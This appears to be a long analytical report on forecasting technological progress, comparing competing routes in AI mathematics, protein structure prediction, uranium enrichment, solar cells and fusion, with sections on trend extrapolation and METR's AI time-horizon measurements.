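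AlphaFold2 combined a neural network with information from related sequences, and neither had been enough alone. Methods based on related sequences improved a great deal after 2012 but stayed far from laboratory accuracy. AlQuraishi's program used a neural network without the information about which positions change together, and it did badly in 2018, though technical problems with his entry may have contributed. The hybrid therefore deserved its own entry on a list of routes to accurate structure prediction.

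The contest may have delayed combining the rival methods. In 2018 Jinbo Xu's group had a better way to predict distances, and Yang Zhang's had a better way to turn predictions into shapes. AlQuraishi thought the two groups together knew enough to build something that might have rivalled AlphaFold. But teams kept their methods secret until the results came out every two years, and the groups' separate scores gave little idea of what they could do together.

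### Three ways to attempt an olympiad problem

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems, each worth seven points, over two days. The cutoff for a gold medal varies from year to year. Contestants have to write proofs, so a correct answer alone earns little.

One way for a machine to compete in a mathematical olympiad is to search for formal proofs. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical arguments precisely enough for a computer to check. A program proposes a step, Lean rejects it or reports what remains to be proved, and the program continues from there. Because the checking is automatic, developers can train the program on millions of its own attempts. The drawback is that someone must first translate the problem into Lean.

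Geometry systems are more specialised. Some turn a diagram into equations and solve them, while DeepMind's AlphaGeometry uses a language model to suggest extra lines and points and a separate program to work out what follows. These systems became very good at geometry, but only one or two of the olympiad's six problems are usually geometry, so they could only contribute to a gold medal.

General language models reason in ordinary prose, so they can attempt problems in any subject without a translation into formal language. But their proofs can contain subtle mistakes, and an expert or another model has to check them.

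| System | Year | Method | Score | Gold cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | Lean search and a geometry system | 28 | 29 |
| OpenAI's experimental model | 2025 | Prose | 35 | 35 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | Prose | 35 | 35 |
| Harmonic's Aristotle | 2025 | Lean search, with prose reasoning and a geometry system | Five of six problems solved | 35 |

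The 2024 result was at silver level, but people had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days. The two prose models kept to the contest's time limits. Olympiad officials marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own.

The 2024 scores made the wrong system look like the favourite for 2025. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI had reached gold and treated AlphaProof's result as the one to beat. Scores from public language models would probably not have changed that view, since the best one MathArena tested on the 2025 problems scored about 13 points, too few for a bronze medal. The models that reached gold had not been released. A common test can rank only the systems that developers enter, and two of the strongest had no public score until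 the day they won gold.

### The forecasts made in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked participants about AI winning olympiad gold. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave the July 2025 result a 2.3% chance, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Both groups were unusually far off on this question. Across all 38 questions with known answers, they were about equally accurate.

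In February 2022, the AI researcher Paul Christiano recorded a disagreement with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. One reader gave 30%. Another had just pushed the price on a new prediction market down from 58% to 40% because they thought it was far too high.

| Forecast of gold by 2025 | Probability | Brier score |
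|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Tournament specialists | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |
| Reader of the post | 30% | 0.49 |
| New prediction market | 40% to 58% | 0.36 to 0.18 |

Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but he gave gold only twice the probability, and both thought it unlikely. Christiano wrote beforehand that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable not to update much about whose judgement to trust. The market price deserves similar caution, because the market had only just opened and one trader could move it by 18 points.

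Christiano's reasoning was better than his forecast of the date. He expected the hardest problems, especially those that fit no standard pattern, to be much harder for machines than the rest. But he realised that a machine might win gold without solving one if any of four contests had a favourable set of problems. A reader who had helped select problems for another competition pointed to 2015, when five of the six problems were of kinds that a specialised program might solve. In 2024, the two problems that DeepMind's systems failed to solve were both in combinatorics, the subject with the fewest standard methods. In 2025, all three gold-level systems failed to solve the same combinatorics problem.

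Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years, with the hardest problem chosen by a rule. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed. But Christiano's rule selected problem 3 whenever problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as in 2024. No announced system solved the selected problem in any year, so the 4% forecast was good, though the outcome would have been debatable under a slightly different rule.

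A stricter definition would also have changed the main result. The IMO Grand Challenge, a public goal the two men were discussing, required an open-source program to produce a proof in Lean. Yudkowsky objected that the open-source condition could make the answer "no" even if the technical capability existed. The Lean requirement had the same weakness, because it would have excluded both models that reached gold in 2025 with proofs written in prose. Christiano conceded the bet.

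### How the mathematical routes merged

The routes were already mixed in 2024. DeepMind had used a language model to translate problems written in ordinary language into Lean for AlphaProof to practise on. Harmonic's system planned its proofs in prose before writing them in Lean. Specialised provers continued to improve. Lean FRO, which develops Lean, records that one called AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a difficult competition for university students.

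In 2026, general language models began to write formal proofs on a scale that no person could. Udinmwen's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude took 11 days to translate the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The translation required no new mathematics. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and put its full results into Lean. A rival project also relied heavily on Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

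On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a particular function equals zero, which determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiled, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Experts had already examined that statement. Several separate programs then checked every step, and two of them have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false step.

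Understanding the proof took longer than checking it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, it still relied on thirteen unproved statements. A much shorter Lean version, about 76,000 lines long, appeared on 25 November.

Forecasters had expected progress to take longer. In 2025, the expert panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the seven Millennium problems by 2040. These problems carry million-dollar prizes and include Navier–Stokes and Riemann. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that even after Navier–Stokes was solved, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another would follow by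 the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

### Who gets the credit for a hybrid

Supporters of general language models, formal verification and human mathematicians can each claim the Riemann proof. Claude is a general language model, and Alpöge said that it far outpaced him near the end. The finished proof was entirely in Lean, without which nobody could have confirmed an argument of that length within a day. Alpöge had also chosen the approach and found a simpler case to start from, so the proof was partly the work of a human mathematician. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a competing draft proof of about 900 pages without AI, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that by Masullo's own account it was far from ready.

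Which technology deserves the most credit depends partly on how the capability is defined. For finding a proof, it is the language model, since Lean only checks arguments. But Lean was just as necessary for producing a proof that other people can trust.

How a judge settles this can matter more than the forecast. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster gave a 60% chance that the first AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would come from formal search, 30% from a language model reasoning in prose, and 10% from something else. The table gives this forecast's Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 2, under four possible rulings.

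| The judge's ruling | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Formal search won | 0.26 |
| The language model won | 0.86 |
| The hybrid counts as "something else" | 1.26 |
| Formal search and the language model each get half | 0.06 |

Giving each of the three entries an equal chance would score 0.67 under any of the first three rulings. By comparison, the forecaster looks skilful under the first ruling and worse than guessing under the next two. Splitting the credit gives the best score, although the forecaster never predicted that the routes would merge.

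Even a ruling chosen in advance can produce an odd result if the methods combine unexpectedly. It is safer to ask several yes-or-no questions about the first system that succeeds and score each one separately. For protein structure, a forecaster could have asked whether that system would use related sequences, contain a trained neural network, assemble fragments, or simulate folding. The answers for AlphaFold2 are yes, yes, no and no, and nobody has to decide whether the related sequences or the neural network deserves the credit.

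These questions cover only the winner, not whether its rivals would have succeeded without it. A forecaster needs to know that to judge how much the arrival time depended on one route. The 2025 olympiad is an unusually clear case, because Harmonic announced its five Lean proofs about a week after the prose models' results. If neither prose model had existed, an AI would still have solved enough problems for gold that month, though Harmonic's system also used some prose reasoning.

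## Uranium enrichment, solar cells and fusion: how representative the surprises are

The surprises in flight, speech recognition and olympiad mathematics may not be typical. Uranium enrichment required several methods used together. In solar cells, the established method won, and in fusion power no method has yet succeeded.

### Five ways to make bomb material

An atomic bomb needs either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% of this isotope, and chemistry can't separate it from the rest. Its atoms are about 1% lighter, so in 1940 American scientists were studying four ways to exploit the difference:

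- **Gas diffusion:** a uranium gas passes through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster.
- **Electromagnetic separation:** magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones bend more.
- **Centrifuge:** a spinning cylinder pushes the heavier gas molecules outwards.
- **Thermal diffusion:** the lighter isotope gathers near the hot wall of a tall pipe and rises.

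Plutonium was a separate route to the bomb. A reactor makes it from ordinary uranium, and chemists can then extract it.

The US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) shows how often opinions about uranium separation changed.

| Date | Whose view | Preferred method |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Many American scientists | Centrifuge |
| July 1941 | British review committee | Gas diffusion |
| Autumn 1942 | American executive committee | Electromagnetic |
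| December 1942 | American review committee | Gas diffusion |
| Mid-1944 | British scientists and Ernest Lawrence, the physicist behind the electromagnetic method | Electromagnetic |

In May 1942 the programme's leaders could not identify a clear front-runner. Lawrence had enriched small samples electromagnetically, but nobody had made a usable barrier for gas diffusion, and no reactor had yet sustained a chain reaction. The leaders recommended developing plutonium and every separation method except thermal diffusion as fast as possible.

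Their main reason for pursuing several methods was time. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes a letter in which James Conant, one of those leaders, estimated that unforeseen delays could put the methods six months or a year apart. Dropping some of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously." If each of four methods faces an independent delay, equally likely to be anything from zero to twelve months, the average delay is six months for a single method and 2.4 months for the least delayed of the four. If all four face the same delay, pursuing them in parallel saves no time.

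The methods did share one large uncertainty, which was how much material a bomb would need. In October 1942 scientists told General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, that the true amount could be anywhere from a tenth of their estimate to ten times it. A higher requirement would delay the bomb whichever method supplied the material.

### How rivals became stages

By mid-1944 every route was in trouble. The electromagnetic plant kept breaking down, the gas diffusion plant still lacked good barriers, and the simplest bomb design did not work with plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory, then suggested using thermal diffusion to enrich the uranium slightly as a first step. The project's leaders had rejected thermal diffusion as a way to do all the enrichment, but the Navy had kept developing it.

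The National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium* describes the resulting sequence. Thermal diffusion raised the concentration of uranium-235 to as much as 0.9%, gas diffusion raised it to between 1.1% and 23% as more of the plant opened, and electromagnetic separation took it up to 90%. Even the first step was useful, because an electromagnetic separator handles a limited flow of atoms. Feeding it uranium with 0.9% uranium-235 instead of 0.7% yields about a quarter more uranium-235, and feeding it uranium with 7% yields about ten times as much.

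According to the Department of Energy, all three plants had to work together to produce enough uranium for the only uranium bomb of the war. In 1942 nobody seems to have listed that combination as a separate possibility. The disjunctive rule would have missed it, because it counts only methods that succeed alone. Suppose three independent methods each have a 20% chance of meeting the deadline. The chance that at least one does is 49%. If the methods could succeed together in a quarter of the remaining cases, the total rises to 62%.

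The first atomic explosion, in July 1945, used plutonium and came three weeks before the uranium bomb. This was a surprise, because in autumn 1942 the chemical company DuPont had thought that mass-producing plutonium by 1945 was at best possible, with a low chance of success. The Nuclear Museum describes Conant as particularly doubtful about it.

The forecasts of the date were better. In May 1941, Arthur Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* gave three to five years as an optimistic estimate for separating enough uranium, and the uranium bomb followed four years and three months later. But Compton's committee discussed only explosions driven by slow neutrons, which would have made a poor bomb. The British committee correctly based its design on fast neutrons but forecast the date less accurately, expecting a bomb in about two years.

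### The centrifuge's second chance

The centrifuge was a reasonable early favorite. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia had already used one to separate chlorine isotopes, and in November 1941 Compton's committee judged it further advanced than gas diffusion. According to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*, Beams's machine achieved only 60% of the separation that theory predicted, so a plant making 100 grams a day might need 25,000 centrifuges instead of 6,000. The full-size model also vibrated badly, and its seals, motors and bearings failed. Groves and Conant recommended against a production plant in November 1942, and limited research continued until January 1944.

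Reed found in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project* that work on the centrifuge had got further than most people realise. By the end, engineers had run a full-scale prototype at nearly production speed, and pilot units had come close to the separation predicted by theory. But they were still far from a plant with thousands of reliable machines, so dropping the centrifuge was probably right given the wartime deadline.

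Wartime experience with centrifuges was a poor guide to how they would later compete with gas diffusion. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009) recounts how American spies learned after the war of Soviet advances that might make centrifuges competitive. The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe, who had worked on centrifuges in Russia, reproduced a machine in Virginia between 1958 and 1960. It used less than ten watts. Its rotor was 33 centimetres long, compared with about 3.5 metres for the longest wartime model (Waters, 2003, *The American Gas Centrifuge*).

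The centrifuge is now the only enrichment process in use. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* puts the centrifuge's electricity use at about 50 kilowatt-hours per unit of separation, compared with 2,500 for gas diffusion. The last large gas diffusion plants, in France and Kentucky, closed in 2012 and 2013, according to the WISE Uranium Project.

The winner therefore depends on how the capability is defined. The centrifuge won for cheap reactor fuel, but a chain of three other methods won for one bomb by August 1945. A forecaster who concluded from this that promising newcomers are the best bet could still have been wrong. The US government abandoned centrifuges again in 1985, partly because a laser method looked promising, but no laser process has yet entered commercial use, and that failure is much less famous than the centrifuge's comeback.

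### Twenty-six kinds of solar cell

Curtright, Morgan and Keith (2008), in *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies*, collected a kind of forecast that most historical cases lack. In 2007 they asked 18 experts for the probability that each of 26 types of solar cell, from ordinary crystalline silicon to designs that barely existed, would reach each of two prices by 2030 and by 2050. The experts also gave a probability for solar cells of any type, including types not on the list.

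The prices were $1.20 and $0.30 per watt of peak output for a finished solar panel, or module. Bulk buyers were then paying about $3.50. Curtright and colleagues chose $0.30 as roughly the price at which solar power could compete in supplying bulk low-carbon electricity. They added $1.20 after the first respondents called that target "way too low."

Average module prices fell below $1.20 in about 2011 or 2012 and below $0.30 by about 2020. We can't calculate exact Brier scores from the published summary, but we can put limits on them. For example, an expert who gave at most a 50% chance to a target that was later met scores at least 0.25 on that forecast.

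| Target for any type | Experts' probabilities | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| $1.20 by 2030 | All at least 70%, and 13 of 18 about 100% | At most about 0.03 |
| $0.30 by 2030 | Above 50% from 7 of 18 | At least 0.15 |
| $0.30 by 2050 | Above 50% from 10 of 18 | At least 0.11 |

The first score is excellent, but the question was easy. Prices fell to the first target about 18 years before the deadline, and an expert who expected this in 2029 could have scored as well as one who expected it in 2012. On the harder target, most of the group was too pessimistic. By 2024, Chinese crystalline silicon modules were selling for about $0.10 per watt, often at a loss. None of the six experts who assessed crystalline silicon in detail had considered a 2030 price below $0.20 plausible, even with much more public support.

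The long list of types makes their caution about $0.30 more striking. If 26 types are independent and equally likely to succeed, each needs only a 2.6% chance for there to be an even chance that at least one succeeds. If each has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. Someone who thought several types had a fair chance could therefore doubt that any would reach the target only by assuming that the types would largely succeed or fail together, or by failing to combine the estimates.

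The experts leaned towards newer materials as the likely winners. Two thin-film designs, cadmium telluride and CIGS (a compound of copper, indium, gallium and selenium), were the only types that all 18 gave at least an even chance of reaching $1.20 by 2050. Eight were virtually certain that cadmium telluride would reach that price by 2030. This was reasonable, since First Solar, the main manufacturer of cadmium telluride modules, got its production cost below a dollar per watt around the end of 2008, before most silicon manufacturers. But crystalline silicon went on to supply well over 90% of the market.

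Curtright and colleagues thought that getting below $1 would probably take "a new class of devices." They had some evidence, since prices had hardly fallen in the previous decade even though capacity had grown nearly tenfold. They recognised that a silicon shortage might explain this, but also considered that the established technology might be running out of improvements. The shortage ended, factories grew, and manufacturers made cells that were more efficient and used less silicon. The established technology got below $1, so a forecaster who expected an outsider to win, as in the familiar stories, would have been wrong.

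The experts do not seem to have favoured their own specialties, since their estimates showed no clear trend with self-rated expertise. Most of them also expected that installing more panels would lower prices more than additional research would. That expectation looks accurate, although Curtright and colleagues advised governments to be cautious about large subsidies for existing panels.

One survey can't show whether such pessimism is typical. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert and model-based forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. The models extrapolated past cost declines based on either time or the amount installed. Their central forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and their ranges included those costs more often. However, all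 the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

Experts may also have reasons to avoid forecasts that sound extreme. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% price fall in ten years, even though solar prices had fallen that fast. But Laura Diaz Anadon, who worked with Meng on the comparison, warned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that it covered one period and a set of correlated energy technologies.

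### Fusion, where no route has won

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel must stay hot and dense enough for long enough for the nuclei to fuse. Tokamaks hold the fuel in a ring with magnetic fields, produced partly by a current driven through the fuel. Stellarators use more complicated magnets and don't need that current. Laser systems crush a tiny pellet so quickly that it burns before it flies apart. Other designs compress the fuel with electric currents or moving magnetic fields.

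Forecasts of fusion power have a poor record. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In 1980 the US Congress set the turn of the century as the target for a demonstration plant. The partners in ITER, a large international tokamak in France, once planned to begin operating it in 2016. Their 2024 schedule moved the start of research to 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation to 2039.

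A more careful US government plan from 1976 gave dates between 1990 and 2005 for a demonstration fusion plant, depending on the budget, and forecast no plant if spending stayed at the lowest level. Actual spending later fell below that level, so the absence of a plant in 2005 doesn't refute the plan's dates.

Fusion physics has improved a great deal. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California used 2.05 megajoules of laser light to get 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a pellet, and its yield has since exceeded 8 megajoules. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for the 2022 shot. In late 2026 no fusion plant was yet supplying electricity to a grid. Several private companies were aiming to build one within about a decade, and Helion had agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft from 2028.

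A hypothetical forecaster in 1976 considers four routes to a commercial plant by 2026. To show what independence between the routes would have implied, the table compares three sets of assumptions, using invented numbers.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one plant | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Each route has an independent 30% chance | 76% | 24% |
| Half the time a shared obstacle stops all four; otherwise each has an independent 60% chance | 49% | 51% |
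| Each route has an independent 5% chance | 19% | 81% |

The first two rows give every route the same 30% chance overall and differ only in the shared obstacle. Including it makes the actual outcome about twice as likely. But the outcome is likelier still under the third row, which treats the routes as independent. Someone who initially considered the three rows equally likely would now give them probabilities of about 15%, 33% and 52%. Decades without a plant are therefore evidence against the confident independent forecast, but we can't tell from them whether the routes share a difficulty or were each less promising than people thought.

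To judge whether the routes to fusion depend on each other, a forecaster has to look at what held each one back. Early magnetic machines lost heat and particles much faster than their designers had hoped, and this affected several designs at once. Laser fusion struggled with uneven compression and inefficient lasers. Nearly all designs still need walls that survive intense neutron bombardment, and those that burn tritium have to make their own because so little occurs naturally. All of them also need to run reliably and sell electricity at a competitive price. These remaining problems suggest that the routes' chances of success are substantially linked, and success in heating the fuel removes only some of the problems.

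Low public funding and cheap rivals also slowed every route. Cheaper solar panels make it harder for any fusion design to compete. But if the capability is plentiful low-carbon electricity, solar and fusion are alternative routes to it, so solar's success is part of the record rather than an outside obstacle to fusion.

### How often the favourite wins

Famous cases can badly distort estimates of how often forecasters pick the wrong winner. Suppose that in 100 contests between technologies the favourite wins 70 and loses 30. If historians retell half of the upsets but only a tenth of the expected results, readers will hear about 15 upsets and 7 expected results. Upsets then make up 68% of the stories, although the true rate is 30%.

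Lists of successful inventions have a second bias, because they omit capabilities that never arrived. A fair sample would include fusion, even though none of the competing approaches has succeeded. Leaving out such cases would make it look as if having several routes nearly always leads to success.

A better sample would start from old documents instead of known outcomes. A researcher could gather government plans, industry roadmaps and expert surveys from, say, 1960 to 2000, keep every capability with at least two named routes, and draw cases at random. People who did not know the outcomes would identify the favourite from the experts' ratings or, if there were none, from each route's funding. Others would record whether the capability arrived by a fixed deadline, which route came first, which later dominated, and whether the winner was among the routes originally named.

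A researcher has to fix in advance the date at which the favourite is identified. Otherwise, someone studying uranium could pick a date that makes the centrifuge, gaseous diffusion or electromagnetic separation the favourite, whichever suits the argument. The researcher also has to record combinations of technologies separately and group cases that share a cause, so that six energy technologies do not count as six unrelated contests.

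The sample would need to be fairly large. If the favourite won six of ten independent cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 30% and 80%. Sixty wins in 100 would narrow that to roughly 50% to 70%. Even then, the result would apply only to capabilities that planners had thought worth writing about.

No collection of this kind appears to have been published. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs* describes a study by Meng and colleagues, published only in 2021, as the first systematic comparison of expert and model-based cost forecasts. The study did not score forecasts of which competing technology would win. The survey by Curtright and colleagues could supply one case for a proper sample, because it recorded the rival technologies and their probabilities before the result was known.

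## Checking the result against the capability's own trend

A forecaster in 2007 could have predicted the price of solar modules by plotting past prices and extending the line, without choosing between silicon and cadmium telluride. Meng and colleagues found that simple extrapolations of this kind came closer to actual energy costs than expert forecasts did. Because this method tracks the capability itself, it gives almost no information about which technology will win. But it requires far fewer judgements than a list of routes, so it is a useful check on the arrival time.

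### S-curves and the envelope over them

A single technology often improves slowly while its developers learn to make it work, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a limit. Its performance over time forms an S, which forecasters usually model with the logistic curve

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where L is the limit, k sets the steepness and m is the date when performance reaches half the limit. The early part of the curve is almost exponential, so early data reveal very little about L. Curves with limits of 100 and 1,000 can fit the same first ten points equally well.

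When one technology's performance levels off, another may take over. The envelope curve traces the best performance any technology has reached by each date, and it can keep rising exponentially even though each technology beneath it levels off.

In the 1950s the physicist Stanley Livingston drew such a curve for particle accelerators. The earliest machines drove particles through one high voltage, and sparks limited that voltage. Cyclotrons gave the particles many small pushes instead, but relativistic effects put the fastest particles out of step with the pushes. Synchrocyclotrons adjusted the timing but needed an enormous magnet, which synchrotrons replaced with a ring of smaller ones. Colliders then fired two beams at each other, which wastes much less energy than hitting a stationary target.

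The table gives energies in billions of electronvolts (GeV). The last column gives the values on a straight line drawn through the 1932 and 1959 machines on a logarithmic scale. The line rises tenfold every 5.9 years.

| Year | Machine | Method | Energy (GeV) | Trend (GeV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | Cockcroft and Walton's | Single high voltage | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| 1939 | Berkeley 60-inch | Cyclotron | 0.016 | 0.011 |
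| 1946 | Berkeley 184-inch | Synchrocyclotron | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 1953 | Cosmotron | Synchrotron | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 1959 | CERN Proton Synchrotron | Synchrotron with stronger focusing | 28 | 28 |
| 1987 | Tevatron | Collider | 1.7 million | 1.7 million |
| 2022 | Large Hadron Collider | Collider | 99 million | 1.5 trillion |

(For colliders, the figure is the energy a single beam would need to produce the same collisions in a stationary target. This is the square of the collision energy in GeV, divided by twice the proton's mass, or 1.88.)

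The pace held through several changes of method, and the trend line was still accurate 28 years after the last data point used to draw it, though such a close match is partly luck. But by 2022 the best machine was about 15,000 times below the trend, because physicists had no cheaper way to reach higher energies than building bigger rings with stronger magnets.

### How to make the check

The measure should apply equally to every route. Single-beam energy doesn't, because it leaves out the main advantage of colliders. Fermilab's new synchrotron reached 400 GeV in 1972, less than a tenth of what the trend implied, so a forecaster using beam energy would have thought the trend had already broken. Clock speed would have been similarly misleading in computing. It stalled in the mid-2000s because faster chips overheated, but calculations per dollar kept rising as manufacturers put more processors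 on each chip.

The forecaster then plots the measure on a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth is a straight line, and marks the dates when the leading method changed. Those dates should come from histories of the field, because choosing them from bends in the line would make every change of method appear to have altered the pace. The most demanding test is to fit the line using only the data before each change and measure how far the later data fall from it.

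If the pace has held, the time remaining is

years left = log(required improvement) / log(yearly growth factor).

A twentyfold improvement takes 8.9 years at 40% growth a year, 11.4 years at 30% and 7.4 years at 50%.

Some general evidence suggests that the pace of improvement usually holds. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, cite several studies in which performance improved exponentially over the long run in every field examined. They concluded that nobody had demonstrated a statistically reliable jump. Some famous jumps could come from gaps in the data, since a fast-improving technology will seem to jump if nobody measures it for five years.

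### Progress in steps

Growth that looks smooth over decades can be very uneven from year to year. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied this with 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. Each of their "capabilities" is one specification of one kind of component, such as the clock speed of memory chips, which is much narrower than human flight. For each year they took the level that only the top 1% of products reached, and they counted an advance when that level exceeded its previous record by more than about 26%.

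In 29 hand-picked capabilities, 49 of the 63 bursts of advance lasted a single observed year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79% of the total gain on average. Part of this pattern comes from the method, because a record of the best level so far always looks like a staircase, and a window that has to start with a large gain will tend to have most of its gain at the start.

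M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict advances in a panel of 204 capabilities. For each year from 2005 to 2023, they trained a model on earlier years and used it to estimate the chance of an advance in each capability. The simple version used four facts about the capability's own history, such as its recent growth and the time since its last advance. A second version added twenty facts about the market, including how many manufacturers competed near the top.

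Advances happened in 262 of 2,393 cases, or 10.9%. The simple model had a Brier score of 0.0980, no better than the 0.0975 from giving every case a 10.9% chance, although a forecaster would not have known that exact rate in advance. The market data made the forecasts worse, with a score of 0.1048. When the larger model gave chances between 30% and 40%, advances followed only 10% of the time.

The study suggests that a forecaster should be wary of naming a specific year, though it did not test long-run trends and so doesn't show that extrapolation fails over twenty years. Suppose a capability is one such advance away from its threshold, and each year brings an advance with an independent 10.9% chance. The median wait is six years, but there is an 11% chance that it ends within a year and a 31% chance that it lasts more than ten. Extrapolating a smooth trend would give a single date without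 showing that spread.

### The length of task an AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of trends in AI capability. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete in half of its attempts. This definition doesn't depend on how the AI works. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the model may finish in much less than two hours.

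GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at about 4.9 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to test such models, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

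These figures were higher than forecasters who relied on the long-run trend had expected. Ajeya Cotra, whose compute-based forecast had also predicted too late a date, described one such error in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was halfway to her median, and by March she thought the forecast was much too conservative.

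The trend had become steeper at about the time the first reasoning model appeared, in September 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at roughly 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated 109 days for the period since 2024 on its old set of tasks and 89 days on a larger one. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, which is eleven months at the fastest of these rates and over two years at the slowest.

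Some of the acceleration may come from the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading models crossed the easier range around 2024. But the rise from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 lies entirely above that range and implies a doubling time of about two and a half months, or five months using the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval. The slope does seem to have changed, and reasoning models are a plausible cause, but developers were increasing their spending on training at the same time.

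Progress may now be speeding up further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. That earlier period already included reasoning models, so they can't fully explain the speed-up. METR thought most of it probably came from AI doing AI research. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

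### Is it the right measure?

An error in the level of a trend affects a forecast less than an error in its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in these times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. With a doubling time of four months, that would shift a forecast by only about five months.

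A more serious objection comes from Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compared METR-style estimates with data on work that OpenAI and Google staff had given to AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If only the level were wrong, a factor of 33 would delay the forecast date by five doublings, or about 20 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, which could delay the date by far more. The comparison is limited because it converts scores on another index into task lengths, some of the tasks staff handed over may have been impossible, and four months is a short period for measuring a slope.

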